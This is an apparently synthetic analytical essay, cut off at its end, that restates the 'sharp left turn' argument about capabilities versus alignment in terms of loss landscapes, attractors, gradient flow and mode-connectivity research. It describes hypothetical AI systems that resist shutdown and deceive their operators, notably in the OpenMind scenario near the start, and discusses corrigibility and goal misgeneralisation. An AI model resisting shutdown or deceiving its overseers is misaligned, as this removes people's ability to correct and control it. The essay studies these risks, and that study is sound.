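# Are Capabilities an Attractor of Training and Alignment Not? The Claim Restated in Terms of Loss Landscapes

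## The argument as first stated, and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that aim at what their designers intend. Capability is how well a system predicts and plans across many tasks, whatever it aims at, so a very capable system can still pursue goals its designers did not intend.

In June 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that training favours capability over alignment. He compared good capabilities to an "attractor well", a hollow into which systems slide from many starting points. He wrote that no comparably strong well draws a system's goals towards the ones its designers want. He expected a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to work far beyond the situations it trained on but its alignment does not.

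### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Write w for the whole list of weights and f_w(x) for the network's output on an input x. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. Over n examples it is usually an average:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here y_i is the right answer for input x_i, and ℓ is the penalty for missing it. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each step moves every weight a short way downhill:

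w_(t+1) = w_t − η ∇L(w_t)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The loss landscape is a surface whose height at each possible setting of the weights is the loss, and training is a descent on this surface. Where the slope for some weight is zero, the step does not change that weight.

Language models go through several rounds of training. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and the loss is its error in predicting the next word or piece of a word. In fine-tuning, they adjust the same weights using a smaller set of chosen examples, such as accurate and polite answers to questions. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a fixed answer. The network produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program runs, or from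 human ratings. Developers do most of their alignment work in these later rounds, though reinforcement learning now builds a good deal of capability too.

An input is out of distribution when it differs in kind from those in training. The training loss has no term for such inputs, so a low loss does not determine what the network will do with them. For example, if four data points lie on a straight line, the line and a curve that wriggles through all four both fit perfectly, but they give very different answers a little beyond the data. Which one a learning method produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Similarly, if two goals lead to identical behaviour in every training situation, they have the same loss, so something else must determine which one the network learns.

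### OpenMind and the capability well

In Soares's story, engineers at an invented company called OpenMind train AI systems in video games and simulations, and find that the systems readily pursue an objective described in English. They train the systems to let certain "operator-designated" characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. They discourage strip-mining in Minecraft to keep side effects low. They also train the systems on moral dilemmas, and the systems learn the right answers as easily as anything else. The engineers conclude that alignment was easy.

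Then one system's abilities begin to generalise. OpenMind had earlier trained it out of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. That lesson carries over to the new situations, but the lesson about accepting shutdown does not. The system starts to avoid shutdown, and to deceive its operators when that helps.

The same engineers trained both capabilities and alignment into the system by much the same means, so Soares has to explain why only the capabilities last. He starts by claiming that a system learns the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking in many different training scenarios. For example, a system that overrates its luck will do badly in both a strategy game and a physics simulation, though the two look nothing alike, and nearly every other environment will also correct that error.

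He adds that these lessons have a simple underlying logical structure, which he compares to arithmetic. If four people empty their bags of apples onto a table and two people divide the heap, a few short rules determine how many apples each of the two gets, and the same rules hold for coins or pebbles. This premise is separate from the one about repetition, since a system could meet the same lesson in a thousand games and still learn something that holds only in games. The simple structure is supposed to make the lesson generalize out of distribution, from Minecraft to biotechnology.

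The resulting well leaves the goal as what Soares calls "a free parameter". A route-finding program uses the same algorithm to reach the hospital and the casino, and improving the algorithm doesn't change where the driver ought to go. Rules for good planning likewise take a goal as an input and work for almost any goal. A free parameter would do no harm if something else fixed it at the right value, so Soares also needs the premise that no comparably strong well pulls the goal towards the intended one. OpenMind's training did produce the behaviour the engineers wanted, but on Soares's account it did so with patches, each tied to the situations it came from, and no common structure extends them to new situations.

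Soares's last premise is that the slide into the capability well breaks alignment the system already had. A system pursuing nearly any goal will do better at it if it keeps running, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown interferes with the goal. He expects growing competence to remove such habits, much as learning arithmetic corrects an old mistake in adding.

This is in slight tension with the free parameter. If the capability well leaves the goal open, then sliding into it should leave a good goal in place as readily as a bad one. The damage follows only if the aligned behaviour is separate from the system's goal, a reflex that the goal gives the system reason to get around, or if the goal itself changes as the system becomes more coherent. *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, a later review of the post, interprets the argument the second way, in terms of gradients. Soares's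 text better supports the first reading, since his examples are shutdown and low impact.

Soares also wrote that language models' ability to answer moral questions as well as other questions is little evidence either way. He expected systems to improve on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, which would create false confidence. He acknowledged the inconvenient consequence that sceptics are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could systems that pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify the thresholds. Evidence about how training shapes goals can therefore count for more against the claim as he framed it than good behaviour in today's models can.

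### The premises in "AGI Ruin"

Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published the same premises in June 2022, in a long numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. *AGI Ruin* is MIRI's later edition of that list, and three of its items state the asymmetry between capabilities and alignment.

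No. 21 explains where the pull comes from. Questions about what the environment is like, or how to find out, have something like a single answer. A system with a false belief makes false predictions, and "reality hits back": the loss rises, and gradient descent corrects the belief. Goals have no single answer. Yudkowsky holds that many different goals are stable, meaning that a system that examined itself would keep the goal it had. If a goal agrees with the loss function on the test cases but departs from it elsewhere, gradient descent does not correct it.

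The contrast is weaker than it first looks, because training also fails to correct a false theory of physics that predicts every training example correctly. The loss measures neither predictions about unseen physics nor unseen moral choices. Continued learning is one thing that could restore the difference. A system that runs experiments after training will keep finding errors in its beliefs, but no experiment shows a goal to be wrong. Steven Byrnes (2025) reconstructs the case along these lines in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, where he writes that humans could generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without end, and that this procedure works in any orderly universe.

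The other is No. 22, which corresponds to Soares's simple logical structure. In it, Yudkowsky claims that a relatively simple core explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and why general intelligence exists instead of many unrelated special-purpose tricks. He also claims that alignment has no such core, and in particular none that gradient descent would easily find. He asserts the claim about alignment more than he argues for it. His support is mostly the history of human evolution, and much of the later dispute is about whether anything better supports the claim.

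No. 23 concerns corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. Yudkowsky calls it "anti-natural" to reasoning about consequences, because being shut down would prevent an agent from completing almost any task ("you can't bring the coffee if you're dead"). He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to cause it.

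The next item clears up the awkwardness in Soares's version by separating two projects. The first is to give a system exactly the values its designers hold. The core of intelligence is neutral toward this project, but human values are too complicated to teach on a first attempt. The second is to make the system corrigible, which the core of intelligence works against. Yudkowsky likens this to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. "Free parameter" describes the first project and "breaks your alignment" the second, and evidence about one does not automatically transfer to the other.

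### The claims pulled apart

Two months later four alignment researchers tried to make the scenario more concrete. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided it into three claims:

- Capabilities will generalise far, to many domains that nobody optimised for. (Optional additions: they will do so in all domains at once, and in a sudden jump.)
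- Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
- Humans will be unable to intervene, because they do not notice in time or because they notice and make too little progress.

They based the first claim on the idea that general intelligence has a core, "a most effective way of updating beliefs and selecting actions". They acknowledged that what this core consists of is speculation, and offered expected-utility maximisation and "doing things for reasons" as candidates. For the second claim, they argued that alignment has no simple core and that corrigibility is anti-natural. They based the third on the difficulty of getting everyone to refrain from building AGI.

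Only the first two claims bear on attractors. The speed of progress and how people respond to it greatly affect how dangerous the outcome would be, but the asymmetry could hold or fail whether progress is slow or comes in sudden jumps.

Some of the mechanisms that Krakovna and her co-authors list for the first claim lie outside gradient descent. For instance, a system might write documents for itself and learn from them, or pick up a better way of reasoning from something in its input. Its abilities would then grow while its weights stayed fixed, and an alignment method that works by adjusting weights could not affect this change. A loss landscape describes what training does to weights, so an argument about landscapes cannot cover these cases on its own. It can at most account for the kind of system that training produces before these mechanisms take effect.

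### Evolution as evidence

Soares and Yudkowsky both rely on the example of human evolution. Natural selection optimised human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes passed on by themselves and their relatives. It produced minds that could reach the Moon, but they wanted food and sex rather than fitness, and once they understood the difference, they invented contraception. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that selection adjusts a genome, which specifies a brain and its reward circuitry, and each brain then learns from scratch, whereas gradient descent trains the network itself. At two updates a second over twenty years, he estimates, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that selection makes, and until culture arrived nearly all of that learning was lost at death. He attributes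 the human leap to the removal of this bottleneck, which AI training does not have. He also argues that contraception does not show a goal failing out of distribution, because ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, whereas the worry about AI concerns one trained system in a new setting. Byrnes, who remains mostly pessimistic, agrees that evolution is "not a great analogy". The formal claim can be judged without the analogy, because mathematics and experiments on networks can address whether gradient descent draws them towards general skill but only weakly constrains their goals.

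Pope also predicts that none of eight alignment techniques will interfere catastrophically with any of eleven recent advances in capability, such as better scaling rules and more efficient number formats. He points out that anyone can test this by choosing one from each list and measuring whether they interfere. But most of the advances he lists are changes in how developers build the next model. Soares worries about what happens when a system starts to reason well in areas where nobody trained it, and compatibility between a fine-tuning method and a new number format is weak evidence about that.

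### What the "well" leaves undefined

Soares did not formally define the well, even when he used the image again in a follow-up post in July 2022. He did not say what space it lies in, what counts as falling into it, or how to compare its strength with another well's. The claim has to cover different learning processes as well as different starting weights, because he says that natural selection stumbled into general intelligence for the same reason. Natural selection has neither a network nor a gradient, so the well cannot simply be a hollow in one network's loss landscape.

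His wording about goals is also inconsistent. In one sentence he denies that alignment has an "analogously-strong" well, which leaves room for a weaker one. In another he says there is "no analogous alignment well to slide into". The difference matters because more training might make up for a weak pull towards the intended goal, but not for the absence of one. A third possibility appears in No. 20 of Yudkowsky's list, where he says that human raters make regular, predictable errors. Learning faithfully from their ratings would then create a displaced pull, towards a goal near the intended one but distinct from it, and more training would only bring the system closer to the wrong goal.

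Readers filled the gap in different ways. One commenter under the post compared capabilities to the Grand Canyon and alignment with human values to a teacup, which makes the question one of target size. Another quoted Ronny Fernandez, who had argued that ideal agency has a short description and that human values and corrigibility do not. A third suspected that the strongest attractor is in "meta ethics", the way a mind weighs its values against one another, and expected many kinds of learner to converge there. By December 2022 a user of LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, had asked how to define the sharp left turn, in a question that appears on the forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page. The commenters' measures may disagree, since training could still reach a goal with a long description from almost any starting point.

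## What it would mean for capability or alignment to be an attractor

In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from the states around it. A pendulum with friction ends up hanging straight down wherever it starts. To apply the term to training, we have to specify what is changing, what it approaches, and which starting points count. Soares did not specify these. There are at least four reasonable ways to do so, and an outcome can be an attractor under one but not another.

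### Why the target has to be a kind of behaviour

The obvious candidate for what training approaches is a particular setting of the weights. That can't be right, because many different settings make a network behave in exactly the same way. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x)

Here w_i is the list of weights coming into neuron i, a_i is the list going out, and σ is a fixed curve that every neuron applies to its input. The output is a sum, so swapping two neurons along with their weights only changes the order of the terms. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) counts the equivalent weight settings that result. A layer of r neurons has r! orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each therefore has about 13 trillion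 weight settings that compute the same function.

These copies can be connected in the loss landscape. In a network that fits the data perfectly but could not do so with one neuron fewer, and whose solution is unique up to reordering, the copies are isolated points. Şimşek and colleagues prove that adding one neuron to each layer joins them all into a single connected region of zero loss. With one hidden layer, the path between copies starts with the extra neuron's outgoing weight at zero, so its incoming weights can change to match those of neuron 1 without affecting the output. The outgoing weight can then shift gradually from neuron 1 to the extra neuron. Neuron 1 is now the spare, and repeating these steps can put the neurons in any order.

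So the target has to be a class of behaviours, which corresponds to the set S of all weight settings whose behaviour has some property, such as predicting new text to within a certain error or pursuing a certain goal in a certain range of situations. Someone then has to choose the tests for that property. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that a training set alone does not determine what counts as "generalizing well", because that depends on which new examples one uses for the evaluation. The same applies to "capable" and "aligned", so a claim that capable networks are an attractor is incomplete until it specifies what they have to be capable of.

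### Starting points that lead to a solution

If the steps of gradient descent become very small, it turns into a smooth motion called gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

For a smooth loss, each starting point has exactly one path. The basin of S, in the flow sense, is the set of starting weights whose path ends in S. Developers draw the starting weights at random, so the natural measure of the basin's size is the probability that a random draw lands in it. Capability is an attractor in this sense if nearly every random start leads to a capable network, with the architecture, data and loss held fixed. Researchers can test this by repeating the training with many random seeds.

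Şimşek and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They trained networks from 50 random starts to imitate a network with four hidden neurons. Networks with five hidden neurons reached a perfect solution from only a fraction of those starts, while networks with 45 did so consistently. A perfect solution existed for both sizes, so we can infer little from its existence about how many starts lead to it.

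### How much of the low-loss region a solution occupies

The volume sense ignores the path. It asks what share of all the low-loss weight settings have the property in question. The Bayesian version gives each setting a prior weight ρ(w), reduces it according to how badly that setting fits the n training examples, and asks how much of the total lies in S:

share of S = ∫_S ρ(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw / ∫ ρ(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw

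Singular learning theory approximates the logarithm of such integrals with its free energy formula.

The prior is needed because ordinary volume can be infinite. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) shows that multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by the same number can leave a network's behaviour unchanged, so the weights that produce one function can extend indefinitely through weight space. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found a simpler cause in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Some pixels were blank in every image they used to compare behaviour, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value. They therefore measure volume as probability under the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights, which is always finite.

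On that measure, the networks that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, have a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000. Any particular trained behaviour is extremely rare in this sense, including a very capable one, so only comparisons between classes of networks are informative. Scherlis and Belrose made one such comparison with two image classifiers, one trained normally and the other trained to do badly on a set of held-out images while still fitting its training data. The second occupied less volume, as they had predicted, though they say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

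If training amounted to a random draw from the low-loss weights, the flow and volume senses would agree. Pakman and colleagues measured the difference between them in small image classifiers whose weights are all +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that classify every training image correctly reach each level of accuracy on new images. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical setting that fit all the training images in their basic network scored 28.5% on new digits, while a network trained by gradients scored 58.7%. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. In every network they tried, the gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30, though it did not always shrink steadily in between.

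When data are scarce, a volume argument can therefore be badly wrong about what training finds. These networks have at most about 152,000 weights, so it is unclear how the result carries over to language models with huge training sets. But even a huge training set may contain few examples that distinguish the intended goal from a similar but unintended one, so the small-data results could be the more relevant ones for goals.

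### Outcomes that different training set-ups share

Soares's argument about many training scenarios requires a third definition, the convergence sense, in which an outcome is an attractor if most of a varied collection of set-ups produce it. The set-ups vary in their data and loss as well as their starting weights. Each has its own loss surface, so identifying such an attractor requires comparing where the different runs end rather than examining a single landscape.

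This requires more than reliability under one set-up. Suppose every random start on chess data produces a good chess player, and every random start on Go data produces a good Go player. Each skill is then an attractor in the flow sense. But if the two kinds of network have nothing useful in common, general capability is still not an attractor in the convergence sense. Natural selection can also count as a set-up under this definition.

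If alignment were an attractor in the convergence sense, systems trained on different tasks would all end up with the intended goal. Hardly anyone expects that from training set-ups chosen at random. Those who think alignment is achievable usually expect developers to choose the set-ups carefully. The convergence sense leaves out that choice unless we restrict the collection of set-ups to carefully chosen ones.

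### Fixed points of a system's revision of itself

The last definition concerns a system that can change itself. If R(m) is the system that m would turn itself into, given the chance, then a fixed point is a system with R(m) = m, one that would leave itself as it is. A fixed point need not attract anything. A ball on a flat table stays where someone puts it, but it doesn't roll back if they move it.

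In a footnote, Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of good meals with a calculation about reproductive success. If other minds are similar, accurate beliefs are an attractor in the self-revision sense, while goals tend to stay as they are. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that many different goals are stable. The commenter who proposed a "meta ethics" attractor thinks that goals do converge. In this view, different parts of a trained system acquire different values and must bargain with each other before the system can act coherently. Many kinds of learner would reach similar bargains. Even if they did, the result might not be the goal the designers intended. Whether a capable system would correct its goals at all is a separate dispute.

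Soares mainly uses the convergence sense of "attractor" to explain why capabilities spread, and something closer to the self-revision sense to predict that a system will discard its habit of accepting shutdown. Most theory and experiments on loss landscapes concern the flow and volume senses. Those results bear on his argument only if there is also reason to think that what holds within one landscape holds across many, or for a system that edits itself.

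### The asymmetry as a pair of probabilities

The asymmetry becomes easier to test as a statement about probabilities. Choose a training set-up at random from some collection. Let C be the event that the resulting system is capable, and let A be the event that it holds the intended goal. The claim is then that

P(C) is high, and P(A | C) is low.

P(A | C) is the probability of alignment among the capable systems only. Both numbers depend on the collection, and the claim is nearly trivial if somebody picks the data and rewards without any regard to the intended goal. P(A | C) will then be low for much the same reason that a person picked at random probably doesn't speak Finnish. Nearly every child learns some language, but fewer than one person in a thousand speaks Finnish. Children who grow up among Finnish speakers learn it reliably, so its rarity doesn't show that it is hard to pass on.

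The contested version of the claim is that P(A | C, D) is also low, where D is the event that the designers chose the data and rewards to produce the intended goal. OpenMind's engineers did so, so Soares's story belongs to this version. Soares also describes alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, made harder by a shortage of time and of people working on the difficult parts. D should therefore be read as covering the methods that developers are likely to have when they need them. The probability could be low with those methods even if it would be high with methods that nobody has found yet.

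Writing the claim this way also separates two things that Soares says about how capability and alignment relate. If the goal is a free parameter, then capability and alignment are independent once D is given:

P(A | C, D) = P(A | D)

If becoming capable breaks alignment, the left side is smaller than the right. Either could be true while the other is false. Independence alone is no reason for pessimism, since P(A | D) might be high. The statement also doesn't require the pull towards the intended goal to be as strong as the pull towards capability, only strong enough to make P(A | C, D) high. Soares's observation that alignment has no "analogously-strong" well therefore would not settle the question even if everyone accepted it.

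### Comparing like with like

The comparison also depends on where the thresholds are set. If "capable" means passing most of a set of exams, and "aligned" means sharing the designers' values in every conceivable situation, then capability will be more likely almost by definition. A deeper problem is that being capable is a generic property, which many different systems can have, whereas holding one particular goal is a specific property. Generic properties are more probable than specific ones even if training treats skills and goals exactly alike. A fair test therefore compares skills and goals that are defined equally specifically.

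Being capable is a generic property, and the comparable property for goals is having some coherent goal, meaning that the system's behaviour in different situations serves the same end. If this is about as common among trained systems as capability is, then training attracts systems to goal-directedness as well as to capability, and only which goal they have is left open. A commenter under Soares's post doubted that the two arrive together, arguing that one may come much earlier even if accurate thinking and coherent pursuit of goals share a deep structure. The commenter's analogy was that matter and energy are equivalent, but people who were about to harness a lot of energy before the industrial revolution would have been wrong to conclude that they would soon manufacture matter in bulk. The argument makes goal-coherence less certain than capability but not improbable, and experiments are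 needed to determine the size of the difference.

The specific counterpart of holding one particular goal is having one narrow skill, and here there are direct measurements. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took language models from the Qwen2.5 family and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, and repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. The narrow skill was answering in the multiple-choice format:

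| Model size | Exam questions in the mixture | Result across 80 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5% | Most scored near zero |
| 0.5 billion weights | 10% | One cluster near zero, another at or above the 25% that guessing earns |
| 0.5 billion weights | Above 20% | All scored around or above the guessing level |
| 1.5 billion weights | 10% | All scored around or above the guessing level |

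The same pattern appears in models trained from scratch. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia language models learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, using ten training runs at each of five model sizes. At the smaller sizes some runs never learned the skill, while at 160 million and 410 million weights all ten did. Runs that learned it did so suddenly, when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint recovered most of the ability.

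So in small models a specific skill can depend on luck, as we might expect a specific goal to. Zhao and colleagues also found this outside the training distribution, when they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that could not, although all had trained on the same kind of data. The claim that capabilities generalise and goals don't is therefore too simple for narrow capabilities.

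The lottery ended when the models got bigger or the data contained more of the skill. An outcome can therefore be specific and still be within reach of training, which counts against any argument for the asymmetry that relies only on the number of possible goals. But the skill differs from a goal that the data never test. A model that fails at multiple-choice questions has a higher loss on them, so a bigger model can lower its loss by learning the format. If the intended goal and a rival goal produce the same behaviour throughout training, they have the same loss, and a bigger model can't lower it by learning the intended one. A fair comparison would be between a skill and a goal that the data test equally often.

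### A loss with one term for skill and one for the goal

A very simple loss makes the possibilities exact. Let the number c stand for capability, with 1 as the best value. Let g stand for the system's goal, and let g₀ be the goal that the training signal in fact rewards:

L(c, g) = (1 − c)² + ε(g − g₀)²

The intended goal is another number, g*, which appears nowhere in the loss. The constant ε sets how much the loss depends on the goal, and it can be read as the share of training examples that test the goal. If every example tests capability and contributes (1 − c)², and a share ε of them also test the goal and contribute (g − g₀)², then the average loss has this form. So ε = 0.001 means that the goal makes a difference on one example in a thousand.

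Gradient flow moves the two numbers separately:

dc/dt = 2(1 − c), so 1 − c(t) = (1 − c(0)) e^(−2t)

dg/dt = −2ε(g − g₀), so g(t) − g₀ = (g(0) − g₀) e^(−2εt)

Each gap shrinks by a constant proportion per unit of time. Closing 90% of the gap takes ln(10)/2, or about 1.15 units of time, for c. For g it takes ln(10)/(2ε), which is about 1,151 units when ε = 0.001.

| Time | Share of c's gap closed | Share of g's gap closed |
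|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 18% |
| 1,151 | over 99.99% | 90% |

If both numbers start one unit away from their targets, the loss starts at 1.001, and fixing c alone lowers it to 0.001. A developer watching the loss would see it fall by 99.9% while the goal had hardly moved, and could reasonably stop training there.

The four definitions describe this loss differently. In the flow sense, every starting point leads to c = 1 and g = g₀ for any ε above zero. Both are therefore complete attractors, and the thousandfold difference in speed appears only if training time is limited. In the volume sense, with a broad prior, the posterior is about 1/√ε times as wide in the g direction as in the c direction, or 32 times for ε = 0.001. It would take a thousand times as many examples to determine g as precisely as c. The convergence sense compares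 many such losses, each with its own g₀. All of them lead to c = 1, but each leads to a different g, which is an exact version of a capability well with a free parameter. The remaining definition involves self-revision, which has no counterpart in this loss.

Scherlis and Belrose use the same kind of mathematics to show that gradient descent does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. On a quadratic loss, a cloud of random starting points contracts exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, and the cloud's shape at any moment generally does not match the loss. In the example above, by time 10 the cloud has shrunk to about two billionths of its original width in the c direction but still has 98% of its original width in the g direction.

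How slowly g changes depends partly on the choice of coordinates. If we write h = √ε·g, the loss becomes (1 − c)² + (h − h₀)², and gradient flow in c and h closes both gaps at the same rate. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, would also remove much of the difference here, but real goals are unlikely to correspond to a single weight that an optimiser can speed up. The increase in loss from holding the wrong goal does not depend on the coordinates, so it is a better measure of how strongly the data favour one goal over another.

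### No pull, weak pull and displaced pull

With ε = 0, the loss has no gradient in the goal g, so g stays where it started. Every point with c = 1 is a perfect solution, whatever the value of g. This is the case of no pull. The final value of g depends on what set it beforehand, such as the random starting weights or an earlier round of training. If an earlier round left g near g*, further training on this loss would leave it there.

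When ε is small but above zero, training pulls the goal towards g₀, but slowly, and a system can become highly capable long before the goal has moved far. More training helps, and so does raising the share of examples that test the goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied a real counterpart of ε. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated mouse in mazes. In one version, the mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" usually led to the same behaviour. They varied the share α of training mazes in which the two goals led to different behaviour, then tested the mouse on mazes of that kind. In this version and in one with keys and chests, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In a third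 version, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough for the mouse to pursue the right goal. Training for much longer helped slightly there, as one would expect of a weak pull.

They also proved that the danger exists in general. They scaled the rewards so that the best possible total is at most 1, and assumed that training stops at any policy whose average reward is within some tolerance of the best. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses reward only in mazes where the two goals differ. If those mazes are a share α of the total, the policy loses at most α on average, so training can stop at it when α is no larger than the tolerance. The theorem shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on inductive bias.

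Developers can strengthen a weak pull by finding the informative cases and training on more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that search for mazes where the mouse earns far less than it could have and train on those mazes more often. With the cheese in the corner, all of these methods produced the right goal at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. The strongest method worked at every positive α they tried, down to one maze in 100,000, though it had access to the exact best score for each maze, which developers would rarely know. At α = 0 there were no informative mazes to find, and the search succeeded only when the researchers let it edit mazes in ways that separated the two goals, which in effect raises α above zero.

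All of this assumes that the reward favours the right goal whenever the two goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. When they are, g₀ differs from g*, and training pulls the system towards g₀. Suppose that g starts at 0, the rewarded goal is g₀ = 1, and the intended goal is g* = 0.8. With ε = 0.001, the system's goal passes 0.8 at about time 805 and continues towards 1. Alignment improves until that point and then worsens, even though the loss falls throughout. With ε = 0.1, the goal passes 0.8 at about time 8. A method that amplifies a weak pull would therefore bring the system to the wrong goal sooner, and correcting the direction of the pull requires a better training signal.

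None of these covers Soares's prediction that growing capability breaks alignment that already exists. In the loss above, g moves in the same way whatever the value of c. To represent his prediction within training, one would have to add a term that joins them, such as κc(g − g_s)², where g_s is a goal that favours staying in operation and κ is a positive constant. For a fixed c, the goal then settles at

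g = (εg₀ + κc·g_s) / (ε + κc)

With c = 0, the goal settles at g₀. With c = 1 and κ nine times as large as ε, it settles nine-tenths of the way from g₀ to g_s. Whether training contains such a term is an empirical question, and the free parameter is no reason to expect one.

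## Do many training paths lead to the same capabilities?

Soares's first premise is that a system learns the same lessons about thinking from very different training scenarios. If he is right, capability is an attractor in the convergence sense. Networks that start from different weights, learn from different data or minimise different losses should end up alike in some way that matters for general skill. Researchers have looked for this similarity in networks' weights, in how they represent their inputs, and in the answers they give.

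### Paths between trained networks

Suppose two training runs end at the weight settings w_A and w_B, and both have a low loss. The points on the straight line between them are

w(t) = (1 − t)·w_A + t·w_B, with t running from 0 to 1.

Image classifiers trained from different random starts can be connected by curved paths along which the loss stays low. The loss usually rises along a straight line between two such networks, but if each had settled in its own hollow, it would rise along every path. Two groups found the low-loss paths independently in 2018, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* and Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. *Loss Surfaces* also showed that two straight segments joined at one bend could be enough. Researchers call the existence of these paths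 mode connectivity, where a mode is a low-loss solution that training has reached.

Linear mode connectivity is stricter. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) defines it as requiring the loss to stay low along the straight line between two solutions. Many researchers take this as a sign that the solutions share a basin, here meaning a single region of low-loss weights with no ridge across it.

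A small example shows one reason the straight line fails. Let σ(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network σ(x) + σ(−x) computes the absolute value of x, with an incoming weight of +1 for neuron 1 and −1 for neuron 2. A second run might learn the same function with the two neurons swapped. Halfway between the two networks, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x. If we swap the second network's neurons before drawing the line, the two networks have the same weights and the loss no longer rises between them.

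In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the neurons in one network to match each with the most similar neuron in another. They found straight paths with no ridge in the loss between some independently trained image classifiers. Reordering was not enough for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer compares two words by taking the dot product of a query vector Qx and a key vector Ky. For any invertible matrix M, replacing Q with MQ and K with (M⁻¹)ᵀK leaves every comparison unchanged, so equivalent weight settings form a continuum. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) allowed for symmetries beyond reordering and found the first straight low-loss paths between independently trained GPT-2 language models.

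There is also a proof for one family of linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that, after a suitable reordering of neurons, a zero-loss path joins any two perfect solutions, though the path may not be straight. Reordering may be needed because the solutions differ by invertible matrices inserted between the layers, and these matrices form two disconnected sets, one with positive determinants and one with negative. Swapping two neurons changes the sign of the determinant and so moves a solution from one set to the other.

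These results support a single well less strongly than they seem to, because a low-loss path between two networks may not mean that they are alike. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a finding from the same year that, as networks get wider, they tend to have straight low-loss paths between them even without matching. The proposed explanation is that each network's layers ignore the directions that the other network uses. The averaged network then contains both solutions and can do well even if they solve the problem differently.

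Networks that solve a task differently can also lie in separate regions of the loss landscape. An image classifier can often identify an object either by its shape or by an incidental cue in the training pictures, such as the background. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2023) found no straight low-loss path between networks that relied on different cues. It argues that if two networks have no such path even after accounting for symmetries, they work by different mechanisms. Both kinds of network had a low training loss, so the loss alone did not determine which mechanism a run learned.

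Most of this work compares runs that share an architecture and a task, so it is only indirect evidence about convergence across different set-ups. A straight line between the weights of a chess program and those of a language model would be meaningless because the weights don't correspond. To compare such different systems, we need a measure that doesn't depend on how the weights are laid out.

### How alike the representations are

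When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the layer's representation of that input. Two networks' lists may have different lengths, and their entries need not correspond, but we can still check whether pairs of inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

One way is to compare nearest neighbours. Take n pictures with captions. For picture i, find the k other pictures whose representations in a vision model are closest to its own, and call this set N_A(i). Then do the same for caption i in a language model to get N_B(i). The neighbour overlap is the average over all i of

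|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

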